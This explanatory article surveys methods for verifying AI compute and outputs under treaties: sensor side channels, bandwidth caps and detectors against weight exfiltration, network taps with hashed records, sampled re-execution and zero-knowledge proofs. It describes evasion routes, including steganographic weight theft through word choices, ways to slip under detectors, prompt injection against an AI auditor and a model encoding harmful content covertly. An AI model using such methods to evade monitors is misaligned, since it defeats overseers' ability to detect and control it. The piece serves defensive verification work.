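This result leaves open whether an observer could read text off a cable. The passages were only 32 tokens long, and the decoder was trained on traces from the same model and given the routing choices at all 24 layers. Nuriyev and Kulp also started with those choices instead of inferring them from physical measurements. Earlier research had inferred such choices from a GPU's performance counters, and Nuriyev and Kulp think power draw or radio emissions could plausibly reveal them too, but they did not try to extract anything from either. If the experts sit on different chips, an observer might only need to see which chip becomes active. On a busy server, though, many users' tokens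 pass through the experts at once, so a sensor would pick up their routing choices mixed together.

If a sensor did recover the text, a person or program would still have to read it and decide whether it is dangerous, as Anthropic's classifiers do. The verifier would then be judging content instead of measuring a physical quantity, and it would still not know who received the text or what it would be used for.

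### Precision and confidentiality

A sensor that can recover what a model wrote can recover it for every user, including patients, lawyers and the operator's own engineers. Nuriyev and Kulp conclude that operators should treat routing traces with the same sensitivity as the text itself. More precise evidence generally helps the verifier check compliance, but it also exposes more of what the operator and its customers have good reason to keep private.

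| Evidence | What a verifier could learn about compliance | What else it might expose |
|---|---|---|
| A site's energy use over a month | A loose ceiling on the amount of computation | How busy the site is |
| Power, read a few times a second | Whether the work resembles training | When training runs start and stop |
| Current in one chip's cable, read millions of times a second | The type of work, more reliably | Possibly the model's structure and weights |
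| Routing choices for each token | Much of the text, at least in short passages | The same text |
| Inputs and outputs | All of the text | The same text |

In the last two rows, the columns are nearly the same. With evidence this detailed, the verifier cannot check what the model wrote without obtaining what the operator wants to protect. This would be a serious obstacle between rival states, since Cankaya assumes that in the worst case the verifier is trying to steal weights, code and training data.

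The trade-off also gives an operator a legitimate reason to obscure what sensors measure. To stop outsiders from reading routing choices, Nuriyev and Kulp suggest adding dummy computation, evening out the load on the experts, shielding the hardware and removing nearby sensors. Most of these measures could also be used to cheat a verifier who relies on power or radio signals. If an inspector finds a rack newly enclosed in metal, the operator may be protecting its customers or concealing a training run, so an agreement would have to state in advance which kinds of shielding are acceptable.

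Cankaya's proposal would record the inputs and outputs directly instead of inferring content from power. They would be judged inside a sealed environment, so that only an agreed verdict leaves it. A verifier who relies on physical sensors should use the coarsest reading that settles the claim, but for a claim about content there may be no such reading.

### When the amount is itself the concern

The objection does not apply when the rule limits a physical quantity. A training run above an agreed limit breaks the agreement whatever the model is for, so the verifier only has to measure that quantity.

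*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), from the UN's scientific advisers, states that current techniques for examining a model's inner workings cannot reliably verify them to other parties, and it calls computing power one of the most promising areas for verification.

A complete shutdown is the simplest case because there is no declared work that could conceal other computation. MIRI has such agreements in mind when it discusses how states might halt AI development. If the 10,000-accelerator site is supposed to be off, its meter should read close to zero instead of 7 megawatts. An unexplained 100 kilowatts could run at most about 140 accelerators, and an inspector can visit the site to find out what is drawing the power.

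But the chips have to be switched off, not just left idle. Based on Kimpson and colleagues' figures for the A100, the uncertainty in an idle card's overhead could in principle conceal 8-bit work equal to about a quarter of the card's 16-bit capacity. A halt that bans training but permits inference is even harder to verify, because the verifier has to distinguish between the two.

### Slowing the theft of a model

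Coarse limits are also useful against theft. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it elsewhere without the developer's safeguards, and the copy is large. Suppose the weights take up 1 terabyte and the building can send out no more than 1 megabyte per second. The theft then takes at least

10^12 bytes / 10^6 bytes per second = 10^6 seconds,

or about 11.6 days. Over an ordinary gigabit link, it would take 2.2 hours. The guard does not need to understand any of the outgoing data for this to work. Nor does the cap prevent useful business, since at about four bytes of text per token, 1 megabyte per second is enough for some 250,000 tokens a second.

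The cap has to cover the whole building. If 10,000 servers could each send 1 megabyte per second, they could divide the weights among them and finish in 100 seconds. A thief can also compress the weights. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 would make the model slightly worse but reduce it to 250 gigabytes, which could be sent out in under three days. The cap only delays the theft, and somebody has to notice it before the transfer finishes.

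Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It calls them preliminary and experimental, and says its systems can block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. The company hopes eventually to set the limits so low that a thief who has broken deep into its systems would still struggle to get the weights out undetected, and says it may one day have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. The safeguards introduced with these limits are meant to stop criminals and other non-state groups, not states that target the company specifically. Anthropic's report gives no figure for the rate, and outsiders have to take the company's word that the limits are in place. That hardly matters for defence, because Anthropic has every reason to protect its own model, but a treaty partner who wanted assurance that the weights were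 safe would need to inspect the limits.

A patient thief can stay within any cap by hiding the weights in the model's ordinary answers. When a model writes, several next words are usually plausible, and the server picks one at random. A thief who controls the server can use those picks to encode the weights, and the answers will still read normally. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes a defence that fixes the random choices in advance. A trusted machine repeats some of the work with the same choices and compares the words. Small numerical differences between machines also cause mismatches, so a careful thief can still hide data, but only in mismatches that could pass for these.

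For one 30-billion-parameter model, Rinberg and colleagues estimated that this would let a thief use less than 0.5 per cent of the outgoing information. Stealing a terabyte model from a service that sends out about a terabyte a day would then take more than 200 days instead of one. If the same fraction applied under a cap of 1 megabyte per second, the theft would take over six years, and the model would probably be worth little by then.

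A follow-up paper, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), suggests that the original detector is less dependable than these figures imply. The researchers applied the detector's rule for judging single tokens to streams of 250 answers from four models, and raised the alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. Rinberg and colleagues had not specified this alarm policy. The detector missed every theft by an attacker who did not know the fixed random choices, and it raised false alarms on nearly every innocent stream. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote both papers.

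The replacement judges whole answers and adds up weak evidence across them. It caught every attacker who did not know the random choices, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms in the tests. An attacker who knew them could restrict the theft to near-ties between words, where innocent mismatches are common. On one of the four models, such an attacker leaked 0.03 bits per token through all 250 answers without setting off the alarm.

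At that rate, stealing a terabyte through a service that generates a million tokens a second would take more than eight years. Stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or seventeen answers as long as those in the nerve agent example.

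## Checking outputs by recording traffic and re-running the work

A power reading cannot show what a model wrote, but a verifier can still check a sample of the text itself. Every answer has to leave the building through a cable. If a device on that cable makes a fixed record of everything that passes, the verifier can later pick entries at random for computers inside the building to examine. The physical part of the scheme then only has to guarantee that the record is complete. This is the main reply to the objection that physical quantities are too coarse to identify harmful outputs.

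Cankaya works out such a scheme in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, which MIRI published as a draft in June 2026 so that specialists could point out errors.

### From the cable to a verdict

The scheme relies on network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable, and on commitments, which are hashes that the tap computes from each batch of data. With SHA-256, a standard method, a hash is 32 bytes long however large the batch is, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second batch with the same hash. The verifier can therefore hold the hashes while the operator keeps the data, and the operator cannot change the data later without the verifier noticing.

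For one user's request, recording takes four steps:

1. The request enters a group of servers and the answer leaves by the same cable. The tap sees both, mixed with file transfers and other users' text.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in batches of an agreed size, without knowing where one answer ends and the next begins.
3. The hashes leave through a fibre splitter, which gives both sides the same copy. The operator recomputes them to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
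4. The operator stores the plain record, along with a manifest that lists which hashes cover which requests.

Checking can wait for months, and takes another four:

1. The verifier chooses hashes at random and sends its choice through a one-way link.
2. The operator feeds the matching traffic and manifest entries into a closed evaluation site in its own building.
3. At least three computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party, compare the traffic with the hashes. They then re-run the declared model on the recorded input and compare the result with the recorded output.
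4. The computers screen the text against the agreed rules. If their verdicts match, a short result leaves the site. When nothing is wrong, it contains only the hashes they checked.

The operator supplies the manifest, but the verifier doesn't have to trust it, because a false entry would not match the recorded traffic.

Re-running a large model takes powerful accelerators, which neither side can fully inspect. Cankaya would still use them but withhold the recorded output from them, so a rigged accelerator cannot fake a match. A small, simple computer sends the input to the accelerator and compares the result with the record.

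The guarantees in this chain differ in kind:

| Guarantee | What it rests on | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The tap receives everything on the cable | Physics: a splitter divides the light and contains no logic | The traffic takes another route |
| The record stays as it was | Cryptography: nobody can find another record with the same hash | The operator claims to have lost the record |
| There is no other route, and nobody swaps the devices | Guards, cameras and inspections | Someone bribes a guard or hides a radio |
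| The verdict is honest | Several computers from rival suppliers | The computers share a flaw |
| The verdict is right | Screening software and agreed rules | The software misreads the text |

The guards' task is the hardest, because a building full of electronics can leak data through radio waves, sound and power lines. Cankaya recommends filters and jamming, and thinks holding hidden traffic below a few kilobits per second is much more achievable than stopping it completely. At 1 kilobit per second, a 1-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak, but a 2-kilobyte answer would take 16 seconds.

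The evaluation site needs stricter protection because the verifier's own computer handles the operator's secrets there, and leaking even a few bits could matter. But the site might fill only three racks, so it would be much easier to guard than a data centre.

### A gateway that neither side has to trust

A tap that only copies traffic would miss messages hidden in how the traffic travels. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway designed to remove these hidden messages. It would sit where traffic enters and leaves the data centre, at a point where the outer layer of encryption has already been removed.

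Each data packet has a header with fields that the sender can partly choose. A client can send one hidden bit per connection by picking port 5000 or 5001. At 1,000 connections a second, this adds up to about 10 megabytes a day. The gateway overwrites such fields with random numbers.

Whoever chose those random numbers could use them to send messages too, so the two sides choose them together. Each side's device commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side can control the result. The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries very little information.

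The hashes could reveal some of the text. If a batch contained a single token, the verifier could hash every token in the vocabulary and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip of the kind used to mine Bitcoin could guess a meaningful sequence of up to about seven tokens within a month. Hashing a hundred packets at a time prevents such guessing.

They also estimate what the record would cost to store. A site with 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second sends out 200 million tokens a second. Streaming services can wrap each token in about 200 bytes of formatting, so a year of output comes to

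2 × 10^8 tokens × 200 bytes × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 1.26 × 10^18 bytes,

or 1,260 petabytes. At €500 for a 28-terabyte drive, the operator would need about €22.5 million of drives, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic, since the operator could compress the record or leave out the formatting.

Nobody has built the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues tested its logic in a Python simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second, while the site in their example sends out 40 gigabytes a second, roughly 8,000 times as much. They point out that other researchers have built devices that clean packet headers at 100 gigabits a second, and that stock exchanges already use taps to record trading. They expect a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months.

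### What an outer tap leaves open

Cankaya and colleagues state that a tap on the outer network is meant to stop the results of hidden work from leaving, and does not directly prevent the work itself. An operator could still train a forbidden model behind the gateway, but could not send the weights out. If anyone outside used the model, its answers would appear in the record.

That would make the hidden work worthless for most purposes, but some results are very short. For example, an operator needs only one bit to learn which of two training methods worked better in a secret experiment. Cankaya and colleagues accept that nobody can block every bit, and say other checks must limit the hidden computation itself.

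In one such check, the verifier re-runs the declared requests from the record to measure how much work they needed, and can compare this with what the hardware could have done in the same time. As with the power meter, the operator can hide work only in the remaining capacity. Cankaya's draft also allows for taps deeper inside the building, around groups of a few hundred accelerators. These would suit inference, because the heavy traffic between chips stays within each group. Training spreads over many groups, so the verifier would have to place taps around the whole cluster or sample traffic on the very fast links inside it.

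The largest remaining leak through the gateway is the model's own text, because a thief can hide data in the choice of words. Cankaya and colleagues calculate from the results of Rinberg and colleagues that about 0.1 bits per token would get through even with the random choices fixed in advance. A site with 200,000 GPUs produces 400 million tokens a second, so the leak adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to move a 1-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that the site runs at full capacity and the operator controls every answer. Even so, the gateway cannot contain a model at a site that large unless re-execution becomes more exact.

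### Outputs that change between runs

The leak exists because the same model can give slightly different results on the same input. Computers round each number to a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. With four digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001. An accelerator adds up thousands of numbers at a time, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests it is processing together. The resulting differences are occasionally large enough to change a word in the model's output.

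A verifier can tolerate such differences or remove them. DiFR, a 2025 method described in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, tolerates them. It feeds the whole recorded answer to the declared model at once, which is faster than regenerating it word by word, and checks statistically whether that model would have produced the answer. It can detect that the operator served a cheaper version of the model with less precise numbers. But an operator can hide some cheating within any tolerance, as with the detectors for stolen weights.

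Cankaya prefers to remove the differences by repeating the arithmetic in exactly the original order. The operator would have to record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips, and how many requests each step processed together. Only the last, a single number, changes from moment to moment. The verifier would not need the same chips, because software can imitate their rounding. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a model with 4 billion parameters, using a program he had not optimised for speed.

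Some evidence suggests that exact repetition is practical for much larger models. Cankaya and colleagues cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which in April 2026 released software that makes its V4 model's results repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed. If operators adopted such methods, the verifier could treat any mismatch as an anomaly, which would largely close the 40-megabit leak.

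### How many records to check

Re-running everything would take about as much hardware as the operator has, so the verifier checks a random sample, as Shavit's inspectors would with chips. If a share p of the records is illicit and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at 0.1 per cent and n at 3,000, this is 1 − 0.999^3,000, or about 95 per cent. The formula does not depend on the size of the site, so 3,000 samples work as well for a hundred thousand accelerators as for a hundred.

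The calculation assumes that the screening flags every illicit record it checks. If it flags only half of them, the effective share falls to 0.05 per cent and the chance of detection to 78 per cent. The verifier can make up for this by checking twice as many records, but checking more records will not help with a kind of violation that the screening never detects.

The size of the site also matters because the formula limits violations as a share of requests, and at a large site even a small share can be many requests. Cankaya's example is a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that answers 17 billion requests a day, of which 0.1 per cent is 17 million. The table shows the verifier's chance of finding violations of different sizes if it checks 3,000 records a day and the screening is perfect.

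| Illicit requests per day | Chance of detection in one day | Chance in thirty days |
|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 95% | Almost certain |
| 1 million | 16% | 99.5% |
| 1, on a single day | 1 in 5.7 million | No better |

Random sampling is therefore suited to detecting large-scale violations by an operator, such as serving an unapproved model or running a long influence campaign. It would almost certainly miss the single request for a nerve agent recipe from the previous section. Catching that request requires screening every conversation, as Anthropic's classifiers do. The verifier could still use sampling to check that the operator runs such a classifier on all its traffic.

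### Proofs that reveal nothing else

The evaluation site exists because the verifier must not see the operator's secrets. A zero-knowledge proof might make the site unnecessary, because it lets the verifier check that a statement is true without seeing the secret data it depends on. The statement here would be "the model with this commitment produced this answer". The operator would compute the proof on its own machines, so the verifier's computers would never handle the weights.

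The obstacle has been the computing time these proofs require. In June 2026, Gloria Z described them as slowing inference by several orders of magnitude. An earlier system, zkLLM, needed 803 seconds on an A100 to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 3,000 proofs a day would require 28 A100s.

In November, Anthropic and researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare released a much faster prototype, FlashProve. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters. Only about 17 billion are active for each token, so the amount of arithmetic to prove is closer to that of the 13-billion-parameter model than to that of a model that uses all 400 billion. One H100 processes about 110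 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor.

FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, which is still far too much to prove every answer. But a sample could be proved with little compute. At 110 tokens a second, one H100 could produce 3,000 such proofs in less than eight hours.

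The harder problem is that FlashProve's proofs apply to a slightly different model from the one operators normally run. The proofs work on whole numbers, while operators normally run models on rounded decimals. In *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, Ticong reports that none of 192 replies tested from the ordinary version matched the whole-number version's first choice of token at every position. An operator would have to either serve customers the whole-number version or use a looser check, which gives weaker assurance.

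Anthropic also does not promise that the published protocol, its formal proof of security and the running code match, so somebody has to compare them by hand. Ticong notes that Anthropic describes the software as an unmaintained research artefact and has announced no plans to use it in its commercial services. Most systems of this kind also require the operator to publish the model's architecture, which Anthropic would not show even to the METR staff working in its offices.

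A valid proof also covers only a single answer, so an operator could prove 3,000 answers honestly and leave out another 1,000. The verifier still needs taps to know which answers exist, and guards to know that the taps capture all of them.

### Fault or cheating

Sooner or later a check will fail. The operator may be unable to produce a record, the re-run may give a different answer, or the evaluation computers may disagree. None of these proves that anyone cheated, because a disk may have failed or a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in memory.

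If one record in 10,000 fails for innocent reasons, a verifier who checks 3,000 a day will see about two failures a week at an honest site. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every such failure as a violation. But if the verifier excuses them all, a cheat can pass off violations as malfunctions.

An operator could also abuse any fixed allowance for lost records. If the agreement lets it lose 0.1 per cent of its records, it can withhold the 0.1 per cent that would incriminate it and claim they were lost. A sample of 3,000 would include about three missing records, which is what the agreement permits. The parties could require duplicate copies to make honest losses very rare, and investigate every loss that still occurred.

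Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn which faults are normal, then agreeing on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends in a finding of error or malice. He does not specify the investigations, and calls the choice partly a political question.

Arms control offers a discouraging precedent. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recounts that Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year while Washington asked for seven. Each government based its number on how much doubt it would accept and how much spying it feared from the inspectors, not on a seismologist's calculation. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

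### Who decides what is harmful

If every part works, the verifier learns that a particular text left the building and that an approved model wrote it in reply to a particular request. This is much more than the verifier could learn from a power meter. Someone still has to judge whether the text breaks the rules, and no physical law or proof guarantees that the judgement is correct.

In Cankaya's draft, software makes this judgement inside the evaluation site. The draft lists some candidate programs but doesn't prescribe one. In one research protocol, an AI auditor reads private files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", which limits what it can leak. Another precedent is Clio, which Anthropic uses to summarise how people use Claude. Clio has caught coordinated misuse, but Anthropic does not let it trigger penalties automatically.

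An AI auditor can make mistakes, and an operator can try to cause them. The text being audited might contain instructions to the auditor, an attack called prompt injection. Or a model might have learned to write harmful content in a code that looks like ordinary prose. In both cases, the screening would pass the text even though the record was complete and authentic.

False alarms are also a problem. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent conversations would flag about 30 of every 3,000. Somebody would have to look at those 30, which might include a patient's questions or a company's plans.

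Storing the traffic helps the verifier because it can screen old traffic again with better software, so a cheat has to evade later versions as well as the current one. But an operator that already knows the current software can privately test disguises against a copy of it, and a violation discovered a year later may already have caused harm.

Some rules also depend on facts that are not in the text. The two people who asked about nerve agent would be easy to tell apart by their words, unless the second also claimed to work at a chemical depot. The tap would record which account sent the request, but the verifier would have to ask the operator who was behind it, and would again be relying on the operator's report.

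### Prototypes and money in late 2026

Engineers have begun to build parts of this. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200s. Amodo, which hosted the current-probe experiment, is also working on hashing packets and wiping memory.

Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted monitoring devices to H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team is trying to defeat the devices. The team controls the test plan and is to publish its results, including the failures. The published designs have lacked this kind of test, but this one covers only two servers. In *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the company says that scaling to a hundred thousand accelerators is an unsolved problem and that the testbed is "not a treaty-grade verification stack".

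Lucid closed a $13 million seed round on 4 November, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026). That is about three times what funders granted in 2024 for research on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. But investors are backing a business product that uses attestation to show where a model ran, so the sum is weak evidence of how much money is available for checking treaties.

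Public funding for this work may follow. In an open letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development (quoted in tomsmilton, *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*). In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues make faster work on verification one of seven areas for American policy, although they are unsure whether slowing AI down would do more good than harm.

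For now, a treaty that paused training would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, makes this point in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* and adds that working verification tools would let the data centres turn back on.
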